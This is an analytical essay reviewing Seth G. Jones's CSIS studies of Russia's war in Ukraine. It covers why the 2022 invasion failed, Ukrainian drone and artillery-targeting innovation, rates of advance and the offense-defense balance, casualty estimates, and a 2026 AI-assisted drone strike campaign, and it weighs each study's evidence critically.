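# Seth G. Jones on the Lessons of the Ukraine War for Drones, Autonomy and Modern Warfare

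## Jones's studies and the first year of the war

Seth G. Jones is an American defense scholar who has written about Russia's war in Ukraine since its first months. He heads the defense and security department at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Before that, according to CSIS, he ran a defense policy center at the RAND Corporation, held posts in the Pentagon, and advised the general in charge of US special operations forces in Afghanistan. His earlier books mostly concern insurgents, terrorists and spies, whereas his Ukraine studies deal with a war between two large armies that use tanks, artillery and, increasingly, drones.

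The series began in June 2022 with CSIS's *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, which Jones wrote alone. A short mapping study followed in September. In November 2022, *Combined Arms Warfare and Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Jones, Harrington and colleagues, compared drone use in Ukraine, in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and in a US exercise in the Indo-Pacific. Jones, McCabe and Palmer (2023) published *Ukrainian Innovation in a War of Attrition* in February. That September, *In the Shadow of Ukraine* (Jones, 2023) examined Russian ideas about future war. CSIS published *Russian Blood and Treasure*, by Jones and Riley McCabe, in July 2026.

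The studies use similar methods. Jones and his co-authors interview Western officials and, from 2023, people who fought on the Ukrainian side, nearly all of them anonymous. They identify trenches and shell craters in satellite images and maintain a map of each army's positions. They take equipment figures from open-source counts such as Oryx, a website that lists losses using photographs and video.

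Deaths are harder to count. To estimate Russian deaths in the first year, Jones and colleagues questioned US and other Western officials in several rounds (the Delphi method) and compared their answers with published estimates. The published estimates ranged from 40,000, the low end of a British range that excluded the Donetsk and Luhansk militias, to the Ukrainian defense ministry's 142,270. Jones and colleagues settled on 60,000 to 70,000, including about 10,000 militia fighters, and concluded that Russia had probably lost more soldiers in one year than in all its wars since World War II combined. The highest figures in their table of those wars add up to a little under 49,400, so their estimate supports the conclusion. The lowest British figure plus the militia dead comes to about 50,000, which exceeds that total by only about 600.

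### Why the invasion failed

In a war of attrition, each side tries to wear the other down by destroying its soldiers and equipment piecemeal. The front barely moves, and the side that can keep replacing its losses wins. In maneuver warfare, an army tries to defeat the enemy quickly through movement and surprise. Its armored columns break through at a weak point and race for the headquarters, depots and roads behind the front. An attacker normally needs combined arms, meaning infantry, armor, artillery and aircraft that cover each other's weaknesses. A soldier in a treeline with an anti-tank missile can easily destroy a tank that has no support. Infantry can clear the treeline, but only if artillery fire forces the defenders to take cover during the assault.

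Russia planned a war of maneuver. Its forces crossed the border on four fronts in February 2022, and some armored units reached the suburbs of Kyiv within 48 hours. By then, in Jones's account, they had outrun their supplies. Marsh and forest kept the columns on the few available roads, which soon filled with Russian vehicles, and the army had no access to the railways that normally carry its heavy equipment. It also failed to guard its supply convoys. When vehicles broke down, crews abandoned them because they lacked spare parts and mechanics. By the time Russian troops secured Hostomel Airport, outside Kyiv, in late February, they no longer had the combat power to take the city.

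The army's structure made this worse. Russia fought in battalion tactical groups, mixed units of roughly 600 to 800 soldiers with their own tanks or mechanized infantry and artillery. About 150 of those soldiers did support work. The US Army, by CSIS's figure, deploys around ten support soldiers for every combat soldier. The two figures are not quite comparable, since one describes a single unit and the other a whole army, but a shortage of support soldiers fits what happened on the road to Kyiv. Combined arms operations also broke down. Jones asks why infantry did not deal with Ukrainian ambushes and why artillery and aircraft did not suppress the anti-tank teams.

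Ukraine kept enough air defenses working, from shoulder-fired Stingers to the long-range S-300, to deter Russian pilots from flying freely over most of the territory it controlled. Without air superiority, Russia had to strike deep targets mainly with cruise missiles, which it launched from Russia, Belarus and ships in the Black Sea.

Jones's other large claim is that the invasion force was far too small to hold what it took. Russia sent between 150,000 and 190,000 soldiers into a country of about 44 million people. That makes 3.4 to 4.3 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, which he rounds to 4. He allows that no exact formula exists, but notes that an occupier has sometimes needed as many as 20 per 1,000 to pacify a hostile population. At that ratio Russia would have needed 880,000 soldiers, roughly five times what it sent. His comparisons are these:

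| Occupying force | Soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| United States in its sector of Germany, end of World War II | 101 |
| United States and Europe in Kosovo, 2000 | 20 |
| United States and Europe in Bosnia, 1995 | 19 |
| United States in Iraq | 7 |
| Russia in Ukraine, 2022 | 4 |
| United States in Afghanistan | 1 |

The calculation shows that Russia could not have occupied the whole of a resisting Ukraine with the army it had. It explains less about Russia's actual defeats, because the ratio concerns policing civilians after a conquest, and the Ukrainian army drove Russia back from Kyiv in the spring of 2022 and from parts of the Kharkiv and Kherson regions that autumn. Jones expected popular resistance to matter a great deal, and civilians did report the position of Russian columns. But the table consists of American and European occupations, while Jones also describes a Russian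 one that relied on deportation, torture and execution. An occupier willing to use those methods may need fewer troops. Jones wrote that the Russian force was too small to hold territory, including cities, "for long". CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* reports that Russia still held about 20 percent of Ukraine in July 2026, including what it had seized before 2022. Russia had spent four years recruiting by then, so its hold on that territory does not test the original force alone.

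The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, argues instead that Russia broke its own doctrine by attacking everywhere at once, with forces that did not match their tasks. The two explanations are compatible, since 190,000 soldiers split evenly over four fronts come to fewer than 48,000 on each. But they imply different remedies. If the problem was too few soldiers, Russia needed a bigger army, whereas on the institute's account it could have done better with the same army by choosing a main objective and then pursuing the others one at a time.

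### Missiles, cyberattacks and what outsiders could see

Russian doctrine had given a central role to precision-guided munitions, which are bombs, shells and missiles that steer themselves to a chosen target. Jones reports that three weeks into the war the Russian air force began to run low on laser- and satellite-guided bombs, and that Russia increasingly relied on unguided shells, rockets and missiles fired by its ground forces.

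He also writes that Russia launched more than 1,100 missiles in the first 21 days of the war and 2,125 in the first 68. That leaves about 1,025 for the last 47 of those days, so the average fell from about 52 a day to about 22, a drop of about 58 percent. The drop would be slightly larger if the first total was well above 1,100.

So Russia did not keep up its opening rate of missile fire, but the totals cannot show why. The drop could mean that Russia was running out of missiles or that it was saving those it had left. Jones says that Russia was reluctant to use part of its stock of Iskander-M ballistic missiles because it wanted them in reserve against NATO. The first salvos were also meant to pin down Ukrainian air defenses, and the second period includes the retreat from Kyiv, when the targets changed. Missile totals also reveal little about guided bombs, the munition for which he reports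 the clearest shortage. Without figures for stocks and production, the drop is consistent with his account but does little to confirm it.

Jones found American parts in the 9M729 cruise missile, including circuit boards and the rails that held them, and expected sanctions to limit Russian production. They may have done so, but Russia continued its long-range strikes with cheaper Shahed drones, which fly into their targets and explode. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* records that by mid-2025 Russia was launching more than 5,000 Shaheds a month. That is over 160 a day, three times the rate of missile launches in the first weeks of the war.

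Cyberattacks accomplished less than many had feared. A day before the invasion, hackers tied to Russian military intelligence released "wipers", programs that overwrite data and can leave a computer unable to start, on hundreds of Ukrainian systems in government, energy, media and finance. Over the next month and a half, more than 40 percent of Russia's destructive attacks targeted critical infrastructure and 32 percent targeted government sites. Jones calls the effort "largely a bust" and credits outside help. US Cyber Command had sent a team to work with Ukrainian specialists, and Microsoft had found wipers in over a dozen Ukrainian networks in January and warned the government. The percentages don't measure damage. His better evidence is that Ukraine's leaders and army kept communicating, which rules out a lasting effect, though perhaps not a few hours of disruption at the start.

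Russia's electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to jam, deceive or locate an enemy, started more strongly than its ground advance. On the first morning Russia jammed Ukrainian air defense radars on every frequency band while decoy drones imitated its aircraft. As losses on the ground mounted, Russian commanders became unwilling to move their sensitive jamming equipment into Ukraine, where the enemy might capture it, and Russia began to lose its advantage in the radio spectrum.

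Jones drew these conclusions after about three months of fighting, mainly from Western officials, published material and maps. Zabrodskyi (2022) had operational data from the Ukrainian General Staff, and warned in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* that many public judgments on the war lacked both supporting data and insight into Ukrainian planning. The June brief has that limitation, and covers Russian mistakes more fully than what Ukraine did right.

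It also covers drones only briefly, and none of its three main findings mentions them. It describes Ukrainian drones marking targets for artillery, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target, then explode against it) helping to stop Russian armor, and Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2s apparently sinking some patrol boats and a landing craft. It also describes Ukraine shooting down or jamming dozens of Russian reconnaissance drones that Russian industry could not quickly replace. In his recommendations, Jones lists drones alongside tanks, rocket launchers and fighter aircraft. Eight months later, he used drones as his leading example of how Ukraine had held out.

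### Innovation from below

By February 2023 the war of maneuver was over, and both armies had dug in along a front of 500 to 600 miles. Russia had held nearly 30 percent of Ukraine a month after the invasion, but Ukrainian counteroffensives had cut that to about 17 percent. Russia was attacking the small city of Bakhmut with waves of infantry, many of them prisoners the private Wagner Group had recruited. Since September, Russia had gained only about 400 square miles on the whole eastern front.

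Jones and colleagues ask how Ukraine stopped Russia's invasion and then drove its forces back. Before the invasion, Russia had nearly five times as many military personnel as Ukraine, eleven times the defense budget and an economy almost eight times as large. Part of their answer is military innovation, which they define as a change in the conduct of war that helps an army generate combat power. They argue that much of this innovation came from junior officers and volunteers, and drones are their main example.

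They divide drone missions into four kinds. The first is finding targets, as when a drone near the front spots Russian infantry and a command center passes the position to howitzer crews. In strike missions, the drone itself attacks, as TB2s did against howitzers, tanks, supply trucks, command posts and air defense systems. For battlefield awareness, drones watch roads and villages, intercept signals and check what a bombardment has destroyed. In information operations, Ukraine posts footage of successful strikes on Telegram, TikTok and Twitter, sometimes without revealing where it came from.

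The aircraft ranged from the TB2, which flies at medium altitude for many hours, to the DJI Mavic, a four-rotor camera drone sold in ordinary shops. The small drones mattered most for reconnaissance near the front. Michigan Public's *In the Russia-Ukraine war, drones are one of the most powerful weapons* (2022) describes a volunteer unit of 23 men who flew such drones, which the NPR reporter Jason Beaubien visited in July 2022. None of the men had served before the invasion. Some of their drones cost a few thousand dollars in an electronics store, and they had raised tens of thousands for a larger fixed-wing model. When they saw a Russian convoy, they called an artillery unit over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and gave the coordinates.

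Kropyva ("nettle"), a mapping and artillery program for tablets, turns that call into data. The operator flies the quadcopter over the front, watches the video and finds the vehicle's position on a digital map that also shows friendly units. The operator marks the target, and the program sends its coordinates to other users, with a short text message if necessary. The data can travel by digital or short-wave radio, or over Starlink where jamming has shut down the mobile network. A command post picks a battery within range. The crew's tablet calculates corrections for the guns, the crew fires, and the quadcopter, if it is still in the air, shows where the shells landed. According to Militarnyi's *Volunteers to provide 100 Kropyva command and control systems*, some brigades have combined reconnaissance, command and artillery in one center built around the program. A developer quoted by the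 Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says the program can also work offline.

The quadcopter is the most vulnerable part of this chain. Its operator has to stay close to the front, and Denis Pasko, who ran a drone school in Zaporizhzhia, told Beaubien that commercial models are very easy to track. Russian forces take over a drone's navigation more often than they shoot it down. A captured drone holds a record of where it took off, which Russian gunners can use to target the people who launched it.

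Kropyva predates the invasion. According to the Substack newsletter xxtomcooperxx, in *….and now something entirely different…*, Russian forces in the fighting after 2014 linked drones, jammers and artillery so well that shells fell within fifteen minutes of a sighting, and artillery caused 80 percent of Ukrainian losses. A volunteer group, Army SOS, asked the military what it needed and built Kropyva within a few months. Al Jazeera's *How Ukraine turns cheap tablets into lethal weapons* found that thousands of Ukrainian service members were using the group's tablets in 2022. Part of Ukraine's apparent wartime improvisation therefore came from eight years of practice and began as a response to a Russian method.

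Delta, a system that combines reports from many sources into one picture of the battlefield, also began small. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes how it grew from a bottom-up tool with a single application into a platform that resembles what the Pentagon has spent decades trying to build. Starlink, by contrast, belonged to a foreign company, SpaceX, which had sent more than 10,000 dishes by June 2022. The dishes reduced the effect of Russian jamming, and some Ukrainian troops strapped terminals to attack drones to steer them by satellite. In February 2023, soldiers complained that new limits from SpaceX had affected some drones, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the brief cites.

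It is unclear whether all this counts as innovation under the authors' own definition, which requires change at the operational level, the level of whole campaigns. Linking thousands of observers to the artillery probably qualifies. A 3D-printed clasp that lets a Mavic drop a grenade is a clever tactic, and the brief calls the use of Starlink "another tactical innovation". The authors also don't measure how much drones contributed. They say innovation "likely" helped, alongside morale, leadership, strategy and Western aid, but they don't separate the effects of these factors. They propose that Ukraine set up a center to evaluate such inventions, which suggests they knew the measurements were missing.

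They are more specific about what held the volunteers back. Volunteer-made software had no official approval, so the army could not spread it across the force, and some officers feared the consequences of using it. Others lacked the radios to run it. Makers of commercial quadcopters changed the firmware from model to model and restricted the programming interfaces to keep their products out of military systems. The state did not pay, so a program could reach only as many units as its developers could fund from private donors. The brief attributes all this to "CSIS interviews", but the endnote lists only one, with the coordinator of a volunteer group that makes rival software, ComBat Vision. He was well placed to know and had an interest in official recognition. Beaubien's self-funded unit supports his account, at least on money.

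Ukraine had just approved Delta for battlefield use when the brief appeared, and Jones and his co-authors wanted Ukraine to go further, with formal permissions for units and foreign funding for developers. They also saw a danger in relying on informal work, because volunteers without access to classified data could not judge every risk in what they built. The state later took over more of the work. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital* describes formal procurement channels that deliver new technology faster and without relying on volunteers.

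None of this, in their view, could replace munitions and heavy weapons. Russia had fired as many as 50,000 shells on some days, and Ukraine had lost more than 50 of its about 124 combat aircraft. The brief therefore calls for the West to provide air defense systems, long-range artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, ammunition and spare parts, and the industrial capacity to keep supplying them (a concern that Jones later extended to US stocks). Like the June 2022 brief, it also recommends providing the MQ-1C, a large American drone. General Atomics, which makes the MQ-1C, helped fund the November 2022 drone report, though CSIS states that neither brief had a direct sponsor.

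The reasoning is sound for the drones of that first year. A quadcopter that finds a howitzer is little use to a battery without shells. It can make each shell more effective, but Ukraine needed more than a favorable ratio of losses. The brief says at one point that Ukraine can win by inflicting greater losses than it suffers, and at another that victory goes to the side that replaces its losses more readily. Russia's army began nearly five times as large, so even at three Russian casualties for each Ukrainian one, Ukraine's army would wear down faster relative to its size, unless Ukraine could recruit better or its allies made up the difference in equipment.

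But that conclusion depended on drones being used mostly to spot targets for artillery. Armies later began using drones as munitions, flying thousands of cheap ones into soldiers and vehicles. By July 2026, drones were responsible for more than 90 percent of Russian casualties, according to some estimates that CSIS cites.

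## Why attacks have been slow since 2023

In June 2023 Ukraine attacked the Russian lines in the south, aiming for the Sea of Azov and the land route between Russia and Crimea. By the end of August its most successful advance, near the town of Robotyne, had gained 7.6 kilometers. That October, Jones, Riley McCabe and Alexander Palmer argued in CSIS's *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine* that progress was slow mainly because the war favored the defender. Jones has repeated this argument in three later briefs, written after Russia became the main attacker.

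The offense-defense balance describes how hard it is, at a given time, to seize territory compared with holding it. When the defense has the advantage, an army can protect its own ground more easily than it can destroy its opponent and take ground. Geography, technology, strategy and how armies use their troops affect the balance, so it can change within a single war.

Jones's main evidence is the rate of advance: the straight-line distance the front moved, divided by the number of days. At Robotyne, 7.6 kilometers over the 85 days from June 4 to August 28 comes to 89 meters a day, which CSIS rounds to 90. In June 2025 Jones and McCabe set that figure beside other offensives in *Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine*, also from CSIS. These are some of them:

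| Offensive | Attacker | Defenses | Meters per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv, September 2022 | Ukraine | Hasty | 7,400 |
| Kursk-Oboyan, July 1943 | Germany | Prepared | 3,220 |
| Kursk, August 2024 | Ukraine | Hasty | 1,250 |
| Kherson, August–November 2022 | Ukraine | Prepared | 590 |
| Avdiivka–Pokrovsk, February 2024–April 2025 | Russia | Fortified | 135 |
| Robotyne, June–August 2023 | Ukraine | Fortified | 90 |
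| Somme, July–November 1916 | Britain and France | Fortified | 80 |
| Kupiansk, November 2024–April 2025 | Russia | Fortified | 50 |

Soldiers build hasty defenses when the enemy is already close. Prepared defenses include some fieldworks, but their builders lack the time or materials for more. Fortified lines have extensive trenches and minefields.

The three Ukrainian offensives of 2022 and 2023, at Kharkiv, Kherson and Robotyne, make the most useful comparison because the same two armies fought them all within a year. Ukraine advanced about 80 times faster at Kharkiv than at Robotyne. The Kherson figure of 590 meters a day includes ground that Russia gave up. According to *Ukraine and the Problem of Restoring Maneuver in Contemporary War* (Kagan, Kagan and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Institute for the Study of War, Ukrainian rockets had disabled the Dnipro crossings that the Russian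 troops there depended on, which forced Russia to withdraw.

### Four explanations for 2023

Jones and colleagues find little evidence that Ukraine's strategy was to blame, as some American officials claimed. Those officials had advised Ukraine to concentrate on Melitopol, but it also attacked toward Berdiansk in the south and around Bakhmut in the east. Russia expected an attack in Zaporizhzhia, built its most extensive defenses there, and would have sent reinforcements to meet a larger attack. The fighting around Bakhmut, they argue, also tied down Russian troops.

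Jones and his co-authors concede that nobody can work out the force ratios from open sources, so their verdict depends on reasoning about what Russia would have done. Russia's actual moves support only part of it. Kagan and colleagues report that Russia shifted most of two airborne divisions to the main sector in time to blunt the attack. Russia could reinforce quickly, as Jones and his co-authors assumed, but the eastern attacks did not pin down enough troops to prevent it.

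The evidence for the second explanation, Russia's defenses, is more direct. Russia had deepened some minefields from 120 meters to 500. On June 8, two Ukrainian brigades tried to cross one north of Robotyne without clearing enough of it. Mines stopped or slowed the vehicles, attack helicopters fired on them, and the crews retreated on foot. Ukraine lost or abandoned at least 25 tanks and fighting vehicles, some of which it later recovered. The terrain also made attacks harder, since the southern front is mostly flat, open fields between rows of trees where Russian anti-tank teams could hide. Jones and colleagues are less impressed by the "dragon's teeth", concrete pyramids meant to block tanks, which varied in quality.

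They also find some evidence that Ukraine lacked the technology for a breakthrough, especially fighter aircraft to attack Russian air defenses and support troops on the ground. In *No silver bullet*, DiMino (2024) disputes the value of the F-16s Ukraine was hoping for. He argues that Russian air defenses would have kept them too far from the front to protect an advance, and that Ukraine's Soviet-built jets already carried many of the same weapons. He blames a shortage of soldiers and poor tactics instead. His broader argument is against Western faith in new weapons, and he cites Jones only on American arms production. Jones and DiMino could both be right about 2023 if Ukraine needed control of the air but a few squadrons of F-16s could not have provided it. That would weaken the brief's recommendation of F-16s as part of the aid that could help Ukraine break through.

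The fourth explanation is force employment, or how an army uses its soldiers and equipment. In the first two weeks of the offensive, Ukraine lost as much as 20 percent of the weapons it sent into battle. It then switched from large mechanized assaults to small groups of infantry, supported by artillery and a few tanks, and tried to destroy Russian guns before advancing. Equipment losses fell to about 10 percent in this next phase. Jones and colleagues find some evidence that the change slowed the offensive. If so, the pace of 90 meters a day reflects both the strength of Russian defenses and how much equipment Ukrainian commanders were willing to lose.

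The brief accepts three explanations but doesn't rank them, and the events of June 8 suggest that ranking them would be difficult because they are connected. The mines held the vehicles in place, the helicopters could attack them because Ukraine did not control the air, and losses of this kind persuaded commanders to stop attacking in large formations.

### The transparent battlefield

Jones and colleagues also suspected that drones favored the defender. Small drones constantly watched the front, so each army could find the other's troops more easily than in past decades. The brief calls this a "transparent battlefield". Guided weapons shortened the time between finding a target and hitting it, and a loitering munition could do both. Attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground, so they must spread out, move more carefully and coordinate each step with suppressive fire. Defenders can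 stay in positions they have already dug, where they are harder to see and hit.

The argument is plausible, but the authors admit they could not establish it. Both sides used drones so widely (some Ukrainian sources reported losing 10,000 a month) that no comparable stretch of front was without them.

The rates of advance don't show whether drones slowed the attacks either. The Somme offensive of 1916, fought without drones, was as slow as the one at Robotyne. In August 2024, when drones were far more common than in 2022, Ukraine surprised weak defenses in Russia's Kursk region and advanced more than a kilometer a day. Drones may still make a fortified line much harder to break.

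The case that drones slowed attacks is stronger after 2023. Kagan and colleagues write that the contest between drones and jamming was only beginning during Ukraine's counteroffensive. By mid-2024 they attributed the static front mainly to the combination of reconnaissance drones, precise artillery and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target through an onboard camera. Mines probably slowed attacks more than drones did at Robotyne, but less afterward.

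### Russia on the offensive

Russia took the initiative at the start of 2024. In January 2026, Jones and McCabe reported in CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* that Russian forces had advanced 15 meters a day at Chasiv Yar, 23 toward Kupiansk and 70 toward Pokrovsk. Their July 2026 CSIS brief gives 50 meters a day toward Kostiantynivka and 90 toward Sloviansk. Ukraine did no better when it counterattacked near Oleksandrivka that year, gaining 12 kilometers in a little over four months, or about 90 meters a day. Both armies slow to this pace when they attack, which is better evidence for a general defensive advantage than anything Jones had in 2023.

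Russian methods also slow the attacks. Commanders send small, often poorly trained squads toward Ukrainian positions to draw fire, then use artillery, FPV drones and glide bombs (ordinary bombs with added wings and satellite guidance) against the positions that open fire. Russia's long-range missiles do little to help these troops. CSIS's *Operational Fires in the Age of Punishment* found that Russia increasingly used them to terrorize civilians and force political concessions, a finding Jones and McCabe adopt. As in 2023, it is hard to tell how much of the slow pace is due to strong defense and how much to weak attacks.

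By CSIS's count, Russia seized 3,604 square kilometers of Ukraine in 2024 and 4,831 in 2025. *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Jan. 28, 2026*, published by Russia Matters using data from the Institute for the Study of War, puts the 2025 total at 2,171 square miles (about 5,600 square kilometers). That is 16 percent more than CSIS found, but still less than 1 percent of Ukraine. In April and May 2026, Russia had a combined net loss of roughly 400 square kilometers, about as much as it gained in an average month of 2025. These were its first monthly net losses since August 2024.

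The human cost has grown much faster than the territory. CSIS gives these cumulative estimates, counted from February 2022:

| Up to | Russian casualties | Russians killed | Ukrainian casualties | Ukrainians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 950,000 | 200,000–250,000 | 400,000 | 60,000–100,000 |
| December 2025 | Nearly 1.2 million | 275,000–325,000 | 500,000–600,000 | 100,000–140,000 |
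| June 2026 | About 1.4 million | 400,000–450,000 | 525,000–625,000 | 125,000–150,000 |

The first row covers killed and wounded, and the later rows also include the missing. Other estimates for 2025 are similar. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Jan. 7, 2026* lists a British figure from June 2025 of more than a million Russian casualties, including 250,000 killed, and an August 2025 estimate by the news outlets Meduza and Mediazona of 219,000 killed. These are only a partial check on the CSIS figures, because CSIS took its 2025 casualty total from the British defense ministry and used Mediazona's data to estimate deaths.

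The last two Russian rows are hard to reconcile. Up to December 2025, at most about 27 percent of Russian casualties had died. Over the next six months, casualties rose by some 200,000 and deaths by at least 75,000, which would mean that 37 percent or more of the new casualties were fatal. The midpoints of the ranges imply over 60 percent. Either the fighting became far deadlier in 2026, or CSIS raised its estimate of earlier deaths, in which case the jump is weak evidence about 2026.

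Equipment losses are weak evidence about the offense-defense balance, though they are easier to document. According to the October 2023 brief, Russia lost 6.7 fighting vehicles for every one Ukraine lost during Ukraine's counteroffensive around Kyiv in early 2022, 3.9 in the summer of 2022 and 2.0 in the summer of 2023. Jones and colleagues take the decline as a sign that Ukraine had to accept heavier losses to attack. According to the June 2025 brief, the ratio rose to nearly 5 when Russia captured Avdiivka, then fell to about 2 by May 2025.

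Russia lost about two vehicles for each Ukrainian one both in 2023, when Ukraine was attacking, and in 2025, when Russia was. If defenders had a strong advantage, the ratio should have been higher in 2025. The comparison is rough because the briefs count slightly different sets of vehicles and the Oryx data do not record where each loss occurred. Russia's use of infantry on foot may also have reduced its vehicle losses without reducing its casualties.

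### What meters per day can measure

The calculated rate of advance depends on which points are used to measure it. In June 2025 CSIS reported that Russia had advanced about 60 kilometers from Avdiivka toward Pokrovsk by that April. In January 2026 it gave just under 50 kilometers for the same offensive, although Russia had spent the intervening months pushing into Pokrovsk itself, so CSIS probably measured between different points. In the January brief, CSIS described the offensive as slower than the Somme, based on a rate of 70 meters a day. Both measurements show a very slow advance, but 60 kilometers over the same period, roughly 680 days, would be almost 90 meters a day, slightly faster than the Somme.

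The reported pace also depends on which offensives are counted. The January brief's headline range of 15 to 70 meters a day covers what it calls Russia's "most prominent offensives". The brief later reports that Russian troops moved 18.5 kilometers toward Huliaipole in about two months, or 297 meters a day, which is more than four times the top of that range. This was the most recent offensive the brief describes.

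Jones and his co-authors say they chose their cases from offensives in which the attacker gained ground without substantial surprise or air superiority. Yet the 2025 table includes Ukraine's 2024 attack on Kursk, which they use to illustrate the benefit of surprise. Kursk is worth including because it shows that fast advances were still possible against unprepared defenders, but it doesn't fit the stated rule. The rule also leaves out attackers who gained nothing, which makes past offensives look faster than they were. In addition, the authors chose cases to cover a range of speeds. They consulted many other cases, but the table alone cannot show that Russia's advance is among the slowest in a century.

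Speed is a poor measure of Russia's progress because, by Jones's own account, Russia is now fighting a war of attrition. *Russia's Aggression in Ukraine Will Persist Through 2026*, published by the London defense institute RUSI, describes the Russian plan as exhausting Ukraine's capacity to resist. In Jones's table, Germany advanced 3,220 meters a day in its failed offensive at Kursk in 1943, while Britain and France advanced 80 meters a day on the Somme in 1916 and won the war two years later.

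A better test is whether Russia can replace its losses. In 2024 DiMino thought time favored Russia, which was recruiting 30,000 soldiers a month from a much larger population than Ukraine's. By the July 2026 brief's estimate, Russia was losing 30,000 to 34,000 soldiers a month and recruiting about 27,000. If those estimates are right and the shortfall persists, it is a bigger problem for Russia than its slow advance.

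The rate of advance in meters per day helps answer the narrower question of how soon Russia could take what it wants by force. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 27, 2026* used the pace since late November 2025 to forecast that Russia was unlikely to seize the rest of Donetsk Oblast before August 2027. Jones and McCabe were writing against politicians and analysts who thought a Russian battlefield victory was near or inevitable. The slow advance is good evidence that victory was not near, but it is weaker evidence against inevitability, because an army can win by exhausting its enemy without ever moving quickly.

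### How dominant is the defense?

The subtitle of the October 2023 brief refers to "a Defense Dominant World". Nine months earlier, the defense scholar Frank Hoffman had objected to such language in *American Defense Priorities After Ukraine*, published in War on the Rocks. Hoffman would keep "dominance" for extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons, against which missile defenses offer little protection. He prefers a continuum along which new weapons and countermeasures keep shifting the balance between offense and defense. That balance also differs between domains. He thinks the attacker has the edge in space, for example, because satellites are fragile and easy to track.

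Hoffman could not have been responding to Jones, and the two largely agree on land warfare. His objection applies more to the brief's subtitle than to its argument, which concerns the ground fighting in Ukraine and allows for change. Jones and his colleagues cited the Normandy campaign of 1944, in which an American army advanced 11 kilometers in 17 days and suffered more than 40,000 casualties. It then broke through the German lines and advanced another 11 kilometers in three days. They considered a similar acceleration in Ukraine possible but unlikely.

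Another objection is that skill could restore maneuver. Hoffman attributes a version of it to the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who compared Ukraine's advance at Kharkiv to Germany's conquest of France in 1940. Jones and colleagues call it "unanswerable" whether a better-executed assault would have succeeded in 2023, but they see little reason to think that better coordination would have been enough. Studies of World War II breakthroughs suggest that firepower, speed, surprise and control of the air mattered alongside combined arms, and Ukraine had neither surprise nor control of the air.

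Kagan and colleagues make the fuller case for maneuver. They want Ukraine to plan a series of limited offensives instead of one decisive campaign or a repeat of 2023 with better training. It should attack where Russian troops are tired from their own offensives and haven't dug deep defenses. Long-range strikes should keep reinforcements away, as the rockets did at Kherson. Each attack should use several new technical advantages at once, before Russia adapts, which may take only two or three weeks. Kagan and colleagues are arguing with analysts who think maneuver has become impossible, a position Jones doesn't take, but they concede that their own approach may not prove feasible.

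Events since the study have given its proposal limited support. The Kursk offensive, which began just after the study was finished, showed that a surprise attack could succeed against a weakly held sector, but by January 2026 Ukraine's foothold in the Kursk and Belgorod regions had shrunk to 4 square miles, according to Russia Matters. Ukraine's counterattacks in 2026 did regain territory from an overstretched Russian army, though at Oleksandrivka they moved no faster than the offensive at Robotyne. Long-range strikes are the part of the proposal that Ukraine has since pursued on a large scale, using drones for much of what air forces did in earlier wars.

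## AI-enabled drones in Ukraine's 2026 strike campaign

In their July 2026 brief for CSIS, Jones and McCabe describe a Ukrainian strike campaign that includes "a major increase in AI that is changing the character of warfare". They collected data on more than 20,000 incidents in which Ukraine struck Russian targets. These included refineries, pumping stations and fuel depots; factories that make missiles, drones and microelectronics; bridges, freight trains, supply trucks and ammunition stores; and military headquarters, ships, radars and jammers.

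Jones and McCabe group the strikes by distance:

| Distance from Ukrainian territory | Examples of targets |
|---|---|
| Under 30 km | Places just across the border, and Russian-held parts of Ukraine such as Crimea |
| 30–300 km | Kursk, Belgorod and Kaluga oblasts |
| Over 300 km | Moscow, St. Petersburg and Ukrainka Air Base, over 6,000 km from Kyiv |

The distance bands are a poor guide to strikes behind the front. All of Crimea lies more than 30 kilometers from any ground Ukraine holds, so Jones and McCabe seem to measure from Ukraine's legal border. On that measure, a strike on a truck 100 kilometers behind Russian lines in occupied Zaporizhzhia counts as short-range. Other analysts treat such attacks separately. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometers struck Russian supply vehicles 130 times in May 2026, continuing a rise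 that began in January.

### Interdiction without airplanes

Air interdiction means attacking supplies, transport and bases before they can affect the fighting at the front. A supply truck on an open road is easier to find than a camouflaged gun. Air forces have traditionally done this work with bombers and fighters, which have to survive over enemy territory. Justin Bronk, in RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026), explains that Ukraine's Soviet-built jets could do little interdiction early in the war because Russian air defenses and fighter patrols were too strong.

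Drones are cheap enough that Ukraine can afford to lose most of them. Bronk describes Ukraine sending waves of hundreds of drones at targets inside Russia several times a week. Russian defenses shoot down or jam most of them, but a few small warheads can seriously damage an oil refinery, which burns easily and is hard to protect.

Jones and McCabe call the campaign "classic air interdiction", carried out with drones and missiles instead of airplanes. The term fits the attacks on trucks and bridges better than those on distant refineries, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drone Disruption* (2026) treats as strategic attack, meaning attacks on the enemy's wider capacity to wage war. Ukraine still uses airplanes as well. According to Bronk, its F-16s, Mirages and MiG-29s routinely launch glide bombs, which can reach targets about 60 kilometers behind Russian lines. They are less effective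 against targets that soon move, he says, because the targeting process is built around the ground forces.

Jones and McCabe write that the strikes have cut Russia's refining capacity, caused gasoline shortages in some areas, disrupted supply lines and largely knocked the Russian navy out of the war. The strikes have not crippled Russia's war effort. A count of incidents could not show such an effect, because it measures how often Ukraine attacked, not how much Russia lost or how quickly it made repairs.

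### What the Hornet does by itself

The brief's main example of AI is the Hornet, a one-way attack drone from a partnership between Ukrainian and American companies. It costs about $6,000 and can fly up to 150 kilometers. Its software searches live video for Russian targets by day or night. It tells real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, and guides the drone in the final phase of the flight.

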